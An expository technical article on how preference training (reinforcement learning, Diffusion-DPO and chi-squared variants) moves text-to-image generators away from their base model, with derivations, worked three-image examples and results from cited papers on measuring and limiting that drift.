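# Why preference training pulls image generators away from their base model, and how KL penalties and fresh samples limit the drift

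## How image generators are trained, and what staying close to the base model means

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large collection of captioned images to produce pictures like them, and the result is called the base model. In preference training, developers adjust the base model to produce more of what people like, using either people's choices between two images or an automatic score that stands in for their judgment.

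Preference training usually raises the score it optimizes, but it also tends to change things unrelated to the preferences. Backgrounds may blur, several images for one prompt may come out nearly identical, or a model that used to draw three apples correctly may now draw four. Drift is any movement of the fine-tuned model's outputs away from those of the base model, whether welcome or not. Some drift is necessary, because a model with none would have learned nothing from the preferences. Separating the welcome drift from the rest requires a mathematical description of what a generator produces, a measure of the distance between two generators, and a formula for where ideal training would end up.

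### From noise to a picture

Many different images fit the prompt "a dog", some better than others. In their MIT course notes, *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, Holderrieth and Erives (2026) therefore treat generation as a random draw from a probability distribution over images. Each prompt has its own distribution, and each run of the generator is a fresh draw from it. The base distribution for a prompt describes how likely the base model is to produce each possible image.

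Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of all good dog pictures. Diffusion models and flow-matching models, the two families behind most current generators, get around this by ruining images and training a network to repair them. Flow matching has the simpler recipe. Take a training image $x_0$ and a noise image $\epsilon$, in which every value is an independent draw from a bell curve, and blend them:

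$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon .$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image, at $t=1$ it is pure static, and in between it is the image with static that increases with $t$. (Holderrieth and Erives reverse the direction of $t$, which makes no substantive difference.) The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the blend changes as $t$ grows. For this blend, the target velocity is $\epsilon - x_0$.

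Diffusion models typically use other blending weights and have the network predict the noise $\epsilon$, from which the velocity can be computed. In the blend above, the velocity equals $(\epsilon - x_t)/(1-t)$, so an error in the predicted noise produces an error in the velocity, scaled by a factor that depends only on $t$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that both families rest on a learned velocity field that carries noise to data.

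The denoising error of a model on an image is the squared error of the network's prediction, averaged over noise levels and draws of noise:

$$E_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\,w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\|^2\,\big],$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$ and $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. Pretraining consists of drawing an image, a noise level and some noise, computing this error, and nudging the weights to lower it, over and over.

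Even a perfect network cannot bring the error to zero, because a heavily noised image is compatible with many clean ones and the guess with the lowest squared error is their average. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) likewise describes the trained velocity as pointing towards the average of the clean images consistent with the noisy one. The denoising error on a single image is therefore hard to interpret by itself, since part of it comes from the ambiguity of the noise. Comparing two models on the same image with the same noise is much more informative, and preference methods rely on this comparison.

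To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, runs the network, takes a small step in the indicated direction towards a cleaner image, and repeats:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + (t_{\text{next}} - t)\,v_\theta(x,t).$$

The early steps set the coarse layout and the later ones fill in detail. In a flow model, the starting noise determines the whole path. A diffusion sampler also adds a little fresh noise at every step, and reducing that noise to zero turns the sampler into a flow model. The added noise matters for reinforcement learning because it gives each step a probability.

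### Why an image's probability is hard to get

A language model makes probabilities easy: it outputs one for each successive word fragment, and their product is the probability of the text. An image generator outputs velocities. To get an exact probability out of a flow model, one has to run the flow backwards from the finished picture to the noise it came from, look up the density of that noise on the bell curve, and correct for how much the flow stretched or squeezed the space along the way:

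$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(x_1) + \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt .$$

The divergence, $\operatorname{div}$, is the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart. In this formula $x_t$ follows the model's own path, so the integral needs many small steps. According to Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, it usually takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network for one image. The divergence also takes a lot of computation. According to Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, the computation grows with the square of the number of values in the image for an exact result, and in proportion to that number for a noisy estimate. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image, which reduces the computation but doesn't change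 how it scales. Preference training would need such a computation for every image in every update.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins for an image's log-probability, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) sorts into two groups. Trajectory methods add up the log-probabilities of the individual denoising steps, which have a simple formula as long as the sampler adds fresh noise. The other methods use the negative of the denoising error, so a low error counts as a high probability. They are justified by a lower bound on the log-probability. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bound to a weighted denoising error in the standard way. The bound requires a particular weighting of noise levels, but practitioners often weight all levels equally.

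The choice of stand-in for an image's probability has large practical effects. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the loss function, the probability estimate and the sampler separately, and found that the probability estimate mattered most. Their best recipe, which uses the denoising error, reached a target score 4.6 times as efficiently as Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses step probabilities. This is good evidence that the denoising error is a useful training signal, but weaker evidence that it tracks the true probability of an image, particularly for images unlike anything the model would generate.

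### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each containing two images for the same prompt. The image someone preferred is called the winner, and the other is called the loser. Hu and colleagues, for instance, train on Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of such choices by real people.

A pair records which image won and leaves open by how much. The Bradley-Terry model fills the gap with an assumption. Every image $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a single number for its quality given the prompt, and the chance that people choose image A over image B depends only on the difference:

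$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(r(A)-r(B))\big)} .$$

When two images for the same prompt have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An image whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these chances, so preference data can't determine the absolute level of the reward.

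With enough pairs, a developer can fit a network to predict the rewards and then use its predictions to train the generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward network and trains the generator directly on the pairs, though it still normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

Bradley-Terry gives each image one number, which puts all images in a single order, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Hu and colleagues illustrate this limitation with rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles can arise when groups of people with different tastes vote on the same pictures. If each image wins two-thirds of the votes against the one it beats, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, so the voters' preferences are missing from the fitted reward.

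### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Their order matters because the divergence is an average over samples from the first distribution.

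For preference training, $p$ is usually the model in training and $q$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the base model. This direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, is called reverse KL. It averages over the images the model now produces and is large when the reference would rarely have produced them. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{model})$, averages over the images the reference produces and is large when the model no longer produces some of them. A model that has stopped producing half of the reference's images can therefore have a moderate reverse KL and an infinite forward KL.

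### The objective and its solution

Most preference training descends from one objective. Maximise the expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving beta.

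The best possible distribution has a closed form:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the reference probabilities, multiply each by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and renormalise. The proof is short. Substituting $p^*$ into the objective turns it into $J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $p = p^*$.

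Suppose a prompt has only three possible images, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the weight of A becomes $0.4 \times e \approx 1.09$, while B and C keep 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing by the total, 1.69, gives new probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. At $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier for A is $e^5 \approx 148$, and its probability rises to about 0.99.

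| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | infinite |

At $\beta = 1$, a model that always draws A scores $1 - 0.92 = 0.08$ on the objective, worse than the untouched base model at 0.40 and far below the optimum at 0.52. At $\beta = 0.2$, the same collapsed model scores 0.817 against an optimum of 0.819, so losing B and C barely lowers the score. This is because the reverse KL, shown in its column of the table, is at most $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ for a model that shifts towards A, even when B and C disappear completely.

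Papers disagree about whether the KL term protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for a finite set of options, the optimum gives nonzero probability to every option the reference allows, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same closed form and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The algebra is right in both, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the example, B and C keep nonzero probability at $\beta = 0.2$, but a set of 24 images would contain only A about 79% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues point to $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting for language models. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two outputs more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, even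 if the reference model gives them equal probability.

How much a model narrows depends mostly on the strength of the KL penalty relative to the spread of the rewards. The type of KL also changes the solution, but it's a mistake to assume that reverse KL narrows a model while forward KL keeps it broad. With forward KL in the objective at $\beta = 0.2$, the three images would end up at about 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04. At $\beta = 0.01$, forward KL puts over 99% on A, just as reverse KL does.

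### Which movement is unwanted

The closed form gives a standard for judging drift. In the example, the developer wanted A to rise from 0.40 to 0.64. B and C should shrink by the same proportion because they have equal rewards, so B should remain twice as likely as C at any beta. GX-Chen and colleagues prove in general that when two outputs have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the reference model. If training leaves B at 0.05 and C at 0.31, their ratio has changed in a way that the preferences don't explain.

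Real training can miss the optimum. The formula treats each prompt separately, but one network serves all prompts, so an update for portraits also changes landscapes. The model can also start to produce some image D that was practically absent from the base distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies an image's weight by at most $\exp(1/\beta)$ before renormalisation, which is 148 at $\beta = 0.2$, so D should stay rare at moderate $\beta$. If D made up a large share of the output at that $\beta$, training would have missed the optimum.

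The reward itself can also be wrong, and then even perfect training gives the wrong result. Image generators train against proxy rewards: networks fitted to a finite set of human choices, or rule-based checks such as a text reader. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of reward hacking in which a proxy is hackable if some model that maximises it scores lower on the true reward than the base model did. The base model is therefore the baseline for judging the result of training, as well as the model that training is meant to stay close to.

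### How researchers measure drift

KL is the obvious measure of how far a model has moved from its base, but Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) note in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that the KL between two models' final images is as hard to compute as the probabilities of those images. In practice, researchers add up the KL of the individual denoising steps. This sum is an upper bound on the KL between the final images, because two models can produce the same images through different intermediate steps. A small sum is therefore good evidence that the model has stayed close to its base on the prompts measured, but a large one may overstate the change.

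Even an exact KL does not measure whether the new images are better or worse, and it can be small when the damage is serious. Suppose a model puts 1% of its output on an image that the base model produces once in a billion draws, and is otherwise unchanged. The reverse KL is only about 0.15. If the proxy mistakenly gives that image a reward of 1,000, the expected reward rises by 10, and the penalty is negligible by comparison. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed more generally that a KL penalty does not fix a reward whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than a bell curve would allow. This argument does not apply to a proxy that runs from 0 to 1, but ordinary reward hacking can still occur.

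An easier check is to score the images with measures that were not used in training. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open-weights generator, to render legible text, using a text-recognition model's score as the reward and no KL penalty. After 600 steps, the text score had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but HPSv3, a predictor of human preference that was not part of the reward, had fallen from 9.70 to 8.11, and a separate aesthetic score had fallen from 5.07 to 4.67. These scores are also proxies, however, and they can disagree. In a second run, on prompts about the number, position and attributes of objects, HPSv3 fell further, from 9.70 to 6.73, but the drift would not have been visible from ClipScore alone, which measures how well an image matches its caption and rose slightly from 28.2 to 28.4.

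Variety has to be measured separately, because every image in a set of near copies may score well. He and colleagues generate a group of images for one prompt, turn each into a list of features with a vision network, and average the distances between all pairs. The average was 21.84 for the base model, 18.15 for the text-trained model and 15.6 for the model trained on object prompts. A drop is not necessarily a fault, because the training objective itself favors some narrowing. In the three-image example, the chance that two draws differ falls from 64% for the base model to 51% at the optimum for $\beta = 1$. The measure also doesn't account for quality, so a model that produced varied but bad images would score well.

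The most concrete measure is performance on prompts that the base model used to get right. GenEval, which consists of the object prompts just mentioned, is one such benchmark. In the text-rendering run, the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, although the reward did not discourage correct counting or placement. After training on GenEval prompts, the text score was slightly higher than before, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. Training on one skill can evidently harm another even when the reverse is not true, and a benchmark detects only the losses that its designers thought to test for.

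Sampling settings can change all of these scores more than training does. Most generators use guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence on the image during sampling. Choi and colleagues, who train without guidance, report a GenEval score of 0.24 for the same base model that He and colleagues put at 0.63. Guidance probably explains most of that gap, which is more than three times the drop from text training. Choi and colleagues also note that guided outputs form a sharper distribution, so guidance also affects variety. To attribute a change to training, one has to sample the base model and the fine-tuned model with the same settings.

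## Training on fixed pairs: the Diffusion-DPO loss and what it leaves free

The formula for ideal training requires a reward for every image, but preference data contains only choices between images. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solve this by treating the model in training as if it were already the ideal model for some reward. They use the formula to work out what that reward would have to be, and adjust the model until the reward fits people's choices. They built this method, DPO, for language models, and Diffusion-DPO adapts it to image generators.

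### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

Taking logarithms of the closed-form solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal model:

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z .$$

The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible image for the prompt, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels. With $w$ for the winner, $l$ for the loser and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$,

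$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p^*(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta\log\frac{p^*(l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right).$$

In the three-image example with $\beta = 1$, the ideal model raises A's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, a log-ratio of 0.48, and lowers B's from 0.40 to 0.24, a log-ratio of −0.52. The log-ratios differ by 1, which matches the reward gap between A and B.

The last step replaces the unknown $p^*$ with the network $p_\theta$ and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $\rho$ for the log-ratio gap, meaning the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The DPO loss is then

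$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(w,l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\big], \qquad \rho = \log\frac{p_\theta(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(l)} .$$

Each update pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$. This weight is one half at the start, when the model equals the reference, and shrinks as the model comes to favor the winner more than the reference does. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving the weight out can make a language model degenerate.

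The derivation is exact, but it requires people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs to determine the reward differences between all possible outputs. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that both outputs in a pair came from the reference model. When a public dataset came from another model, they first train the reference on the preferred outputs to reduce the mismatch. This mismatch is common with images. For example, Hu and colleagues, in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, train both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL on Pick-a-Pic, and one set of pairs can't be a representative sample from two different generators.

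### Replacing probabilities with denoising errors

An image generator doesn't supply the log-probabilities in this loss. Diffusion-DPO replaces them in four steps, some of which are safer than others.

1. The method considers the whole denoising chain, from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$, and penalises the KL divergence between chains. Since the chain KL is an upper bound on the KL between finished images, this penalty is stricter than the original. The reward of an image becomes an average of the chain's log-ratio over all the chains that could have produced that image.
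2. This average sits inside $-\log\sigma$, where it is awkward to compute. The function is convex, so Jensen's inequality says that moving the average outside can only raise the loss. Training therefore minimises an upper bound. A chain's log-ratio is also a sum over $T$ steps, so one randomly chosen step, multiplied by $T$, can stand in for the sum.
3. Averaging over the chains that could have produced an image would mean running the model in reverse from that image. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished image instead. This is an approximation and gives no bound in either direction. It should be best near the base model, whose pretraining taught it to reverse exactly this noising process.
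4. Each denoising step is a bell curve around the network's prediction, so the log-ratio of two models at a step reduces to a difference between squared errors.

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, give the same division between the Jensen bound and the later approximation. Write $e_\theta(x)$ for the squared error of the model's noise prediction on a noised copy of image $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the frozen reference model's error on the same copy. The result is

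$$L_{\text{Diff-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\big[(e_\theta(w)-e_{\text{ref}}(w)) - (e_\theta(l)-e_{\text{ref}}(l))\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $\omega_t$ weights the noise levels and the average runs over pairs, noise levels and noise. The loss falls when the model improves on the reference by more for the winner than for the loser.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that replacing noise errors with velocity errors adapts the same expression to flow-matching models, giving FlowDPO. They also use half the squared errors and omit $T\omega_t$, in effect absorbing both factors into beta. Beta values are therefore hard to compare between implementations, and even harder to compare with those used for language models.

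### The KL penalty is no longer a separate term

The objective began with a KL penalty, and neither loss contains one. The reference model remains only as an offset in the log-ratios, and only at the two images in each pair. Suppose the training data for the three-image prompt consists of one pair, in which A beat B, and compare two models at $\beta = 1$:

| Model | A | B | C | Log-ratio gap, A over B | Loss on the pair | Reverse KL from base (nats) |
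|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Near model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Far model | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The far model divides the near model's probabilities for A and B by twenty and gives the freed probability to C. Dividing both by the same number leaves the gap unchanged, so the two models have the same loss. But their scores differ widely under the original objective. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the near model scores 0.50, close to the optimum of 0.52, and the far model scores −1.36.

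If the data also recorded that A beat C, the loss would distinguish the two models, because it would be 0.51 on that pair for the near model and 4.17 for the far one. But a prompt has an enormous number of possible images, and Pick-a-Pic v2 has, by Jiang and colleagues' count, about 900,000 pairs for 58,000 prompts, or roughly 15 pairs per prompt. Those pairs constrain the relative probabilities of the images they contain but not their total probability, so training can shift probability to images that appear in no pair, whether good or bad.

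Training starts at the base model and takes small steps, and the weights that affect the two images in a pair usually affect similar images too. This often keeps the model's outputs sensible, but the shared weights can also have the opposite effect. The winner and loser have the same prompt and may share most of their content, so the upward push on one and the downward push on the other largely cancel. The remaining change separates the two images, and the loss does not penalize that change for making both less likely.

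In an image generator, the equivalent of the far model is a network that gets worse at denoising both images in a pair. Suppose the reference has an error of 0.30 on each image. A model with errors of 0.29 on the winner and 0.34 on the loser has a difference of −0.05 inside the brackets. A model with errors of 0.33 and 0.38 has the same difference, and therefore the same loss, although it is worse than the reference at denoising the winner. Fu and colleagues saw both errors rise this way while training Stable Diffusion 1.5.

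True probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that images A and B lose goes to other images. Denoising errors don't have to balance in this way, because they only give a lower bound on log-probability, and that bound can become looser for every image at once. Pretraining has also already pushed the errors towards a floor, which leaves more room to raise them than to lower them. Increasing the loser's error is therefore an easy way to widen the gap, and rising errors on both images don't by themselves show which images the model now produces instead.

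### What beta controls

Beta is still in the loss, so it must do something. To see what, expand the loss around the base model, with $z = \beta\rho$:

$$-\log\sigma(z) = \log 2 - \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8} - \cdots$$

The $-z/2$ term rewards a wider gap, and the $z^2/8$ term penalises the square of the gap. Together they reach their minimum at $z = 2$, or $\rho = 2/\beta$, so a larger beta favours a smaller departure. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, derive this split for a whole family of losses used on language models. The squared penalty is an average over the training pairs, whereas KL is an average over what the model produces. They make the comparison through the gradient:

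$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big)^{2}\right],$$

with the gradient acting only on the term in brackets and not on the choice of samples. Lowering the KL thus also means shrinking squared log-ratios, but on the model's own samples. The near and far models have the same squared gap on the training pair, about 1.21. Half the squared log-ratio, averaged over each model's own samples, is about 0.10 for the near model and 1.35 for the far one.

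The quadratic approximation also fails away from the base model. At $z = 4$, it puts the loss back at its starting value of 0.69, which would pull the model back towards the base. The real loss there is 0.02 and still falling. The gradient's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, but it still pushes the model outwards. Squared and hinge losses, which Tang and colleagues include in the same family, stop pushing or push back once the gap is large enough, whereas DPO's push only weakens.

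When people disagree about which image is better, the average loss can have a minimum at a finite gap. If A beats B in 73% of choices, the minimum is at $z = 1$. If A always wins, the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when a dataset has one labelled pair per prompt, the models that minimise the loss don't depend on the reference, whatever the value of beta. The loss approaches zero as the loser's probability approaches zero, provided the winner keeps some probability, however small. A model that produced A once in 10,000 draws, never produced B, and produced C the rest of the time would therefore minimise the loss.

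Training is milder in practice because developers stop long before the minimum and often use weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. The reference model and beta then affect the result by shaping the path that training takes. Beta sets how wide the gap must become before a pair's gradient weight shrinks. The weight falls to 0.018 at a gap of 4 nats when $\beta = 1$, and at 40 nats when $\beta = 0.1$. How close the model stays to its base also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which appears in the KL-regularised objective.

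Hu, Kong and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the labels, a DPO-type loss that improves the base model on its weak prompts must move it away from the ideal on prompts where it was already ideal. At the base model the gap is zero, and for almost any set of preferences some other gap gives a lower loss, so training moves the model regardless of how good it was. How damaging this is depends on the ideal, which they define as a model whose outputs reflect people's preferences in proportion. The KL-regularised objective favours the highest-reward images more strongly than that, so by its standard some of this movement is desirable.

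Tang and colleagues measured how well the penalty on pairs controls KL. They trained language models to summarise text, using a squared loss and a range of betas, and recorded the penalty and the KL during training. With a large beta, the two rose together. With a small beta, the squared penalty grew quickly and stopped tracking the KL. In the region where they agreed, the KL went from about 0.3 to 32 while the penalty went from about 0.03 to 3.2. Tang and colleagues describe the KL as varying by an order of magnitude more. Its absolute range was about ten times larger, but both grew by a factor of about 100. The loss of agreement at small beta is more worrying, because that is where a developer would most need the penalty to work.

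They also built an artificial case in which the two measures behave differently. The reference and the data are each a mixture of three bell curves, and training can only shift the reference sideways. Both measures are zero with no shift, but the penalty on the data has other local minima at larger shifts. Training that reduces this penalty step by step can settle in one of those minima and never return to the base model.

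In separate summarisation runs, an 11-billion-parameter preference model scored the summaries. As the KL grew, the scores first rose and then fell. Runs with different betas followed much the same curve, and Tang and colleagues infer that for a given beta one can probably reach a chosen KL by picking the number of training steps. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO easily reached a large KL and produced worse summaries, while with $\beta = 100$ it stayed too close to the base model to do its best. This is consistent with beta slowing the drift more than setting a fixed limit on it. The expansion also applies to Diffusion-DPO once denoising errors replace the log-ratios. However, the agreement between the penalty and the KL was measured in language models, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for images.

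### The coverage argument

Why should training on fixed pairs differ from reinforcement learning if both start from the same objective? Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, answer with coverage, which describes how well the available data represents the outputs of the model one hopes to train. They distinguish two conditions:

- Global coverage holds with constant $C$ if no candidate model makes any output more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does.
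- Local coverage asks for such a constant only among models within a certain KL of the reference.

Song and colleagues first show that DPO can fail badly without global coverage. For example, a reference language model might give two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never give a third. If DPO learns the rewards of the two known answers almost perfectly, with both only 0.01 too low, then at $\beta = 0.1$ each log-ratio is 0.1 too low, and each answer has about 10% less probability than it should. The third answer gets the missing 10%, and since the reference never gives that answer, the reverse KL is infinite. DPO fails here even though they assume it learns rewards more accurately than preference data allows, since pairs determine rewards only up to a constant.

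They prove that with global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implied reward on samples from the reference. Reinforcement learning gets a bound of the same form with the smaller, local constant. Suppose every learned reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. The trained model must score at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, and its expected reward can be at most $2R$ higher, so its KL can't exceed $2R/\beta$. The local constant is enough because the bound only has to cover models within that distance. The reinforcement learning here learns its reward from the same fixed pairs as DPO. Its fresh samples carry no new human labels, but in the proof they let the algorithm measure and limit its own KL.

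The assumptions favour reinforcement learning somewhat. The learned reward has to be bounded, or the same counterexample applies to reinforcement learning too. Developers can clip an explicit reward, but DPO's reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. The local constant, though finite, can grow exponentially with the KL, so the guarantee may be too weak to use. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that limiting KL under the model's own samples provides a guarantee that accurate rewards on the data alone do not.

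Song and colleagues tested this by adding such a penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task, the KL fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and their win rates rose by 4 and 6 percentage points, respectively. Comparisons for image models also use fresh labels and change the loss in other ways.

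Training can move probability to outputs outside the data that are better than those in it. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 possible answers by 16 shared features and trained on comparisons among the first 50. DPO made the preferred answers in the data less likely and the best answer, which the data did not contain, more likely, because the shared features let it generalise correctly. When they repeated the test with 500 answers that shared no features, and data on only half of them, the unseen answers again gained probability on average, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good. So when the winner and loser both become less likely, the model may be getting better or worse, depending on whether the outputs the network represents as similar are also ones people like about equally.

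An image generator that adds Gaussian noise gives every image some density, though a negligible one for most images, so infinite KL is a limiting case. The practical equivalent of an impossible output is an image that the base model would almost never produce. Coverage is also harder to achieve than with a handful of answers, because the pairs are isolated points in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and the model's behaviour between them depends on how the network generalises. Problems can arise even in two dimensions. Jiang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters, labelled half the clusters as good, and applied Diffusion-DPO. The outputs departed from the ideal distribution and, with longer training, collapsed onto part of it. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO offers little reassurance for a real image generator, because the global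 constant would be enormous.

### A stronger penalty: chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the fixed pairs but changes the measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio $p/p_{\text{ref}}$ itself, up to a constant shift and scale, while KL averages its logarithm. Chi-squared therefore penalizes images that are rare under the reference model far more. In the earlier example, where a model puts 1% of its output on a one-in-a-billion image, the reverse KL was only about 0.15, but the average ratio is about 100,000.

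Their objective subtracts both penalties. Repeating the DPO derivation with it replaces the logarithm of the ratio $u = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ with

$$\phi(u) = u + \log u ,$$

and clips the resulting difference. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the ideal model can now raise an image's probability by a factor of order $1 + R/\beta$, where KL alone allows a factor of order $\exp(R/\beta)$. In the three-image example at $\beta = 0.2$, the ideal probabilities become about 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, compared with 0.990, 0.007 and 0.003 under KL. The new loss also separates the near and far models. At $\beta = 1$ and without clipping, they score 0.12 and 0.28 on the A-over-B pair, because the added $u$ term favours keeping the winner common.

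Huang and colleagues show the benefit with an example of four possible outputs, recast here as images. An ordinary image has a base probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare images have a probability of 0.05 each, but one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. A dull image has the remaining probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0. Ten pairs drawn from the base model include neither rare image about 12% of the time, and the data then can't show which of the two is good. If the learner guesses wrong, the KL solution at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the bad rare image a probability of 0.94 and the ordinary one 0.06, and the expected true reward falls from the base model's 0.30 to 0.03. With the mixed penalty, the bad image gets 0.26 and the ordinary one 0.72, and the expected true reward rises to 0.36.

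In this example, DPO makes every image in the training pairs less likely, including the winners. The example is contrived because the learner may only consider reward functions that rate one of the rare images as excellent, but a network that generalises badly can make the same kind of mistake. A larger beta is a poor fix for DPO. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which every beta makes DPO either overconfident or too conservative.

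Their theorem compares the trained model with any other model $q$. If $n$ is the number of pairs and $C_q$ is the average of $q/p_{\text{ref}}$ over samples from $q$, the shortfall in expected reward is of order $\sqrt{C_q/n}$, multiplied by factors for the size of the model class and the range of the rewards. DPO's comparable guarantees depend on the worst-covered model in the class. So with enough pairs, the new method is guaranteed to come close to the expected reward of any model the data covers well, even if the data covers other models poorly.

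The assumptions are substantial:

- The pairs come from the reference model, and preferences follow Bradley-Terry with bounded rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give the same kind of guarantee for general preferences, which may include cycles.
- The class of models contains the ideal model for the mixed penalty, and training finds the best fit in that class.
- The rewards implied by every model in the class have a bounded range, on unseen outputs as well as on those in the pairs.
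- Beta suits the comparison model, whose coverage the developer doesn't know. A beta chosen without that knowledge gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

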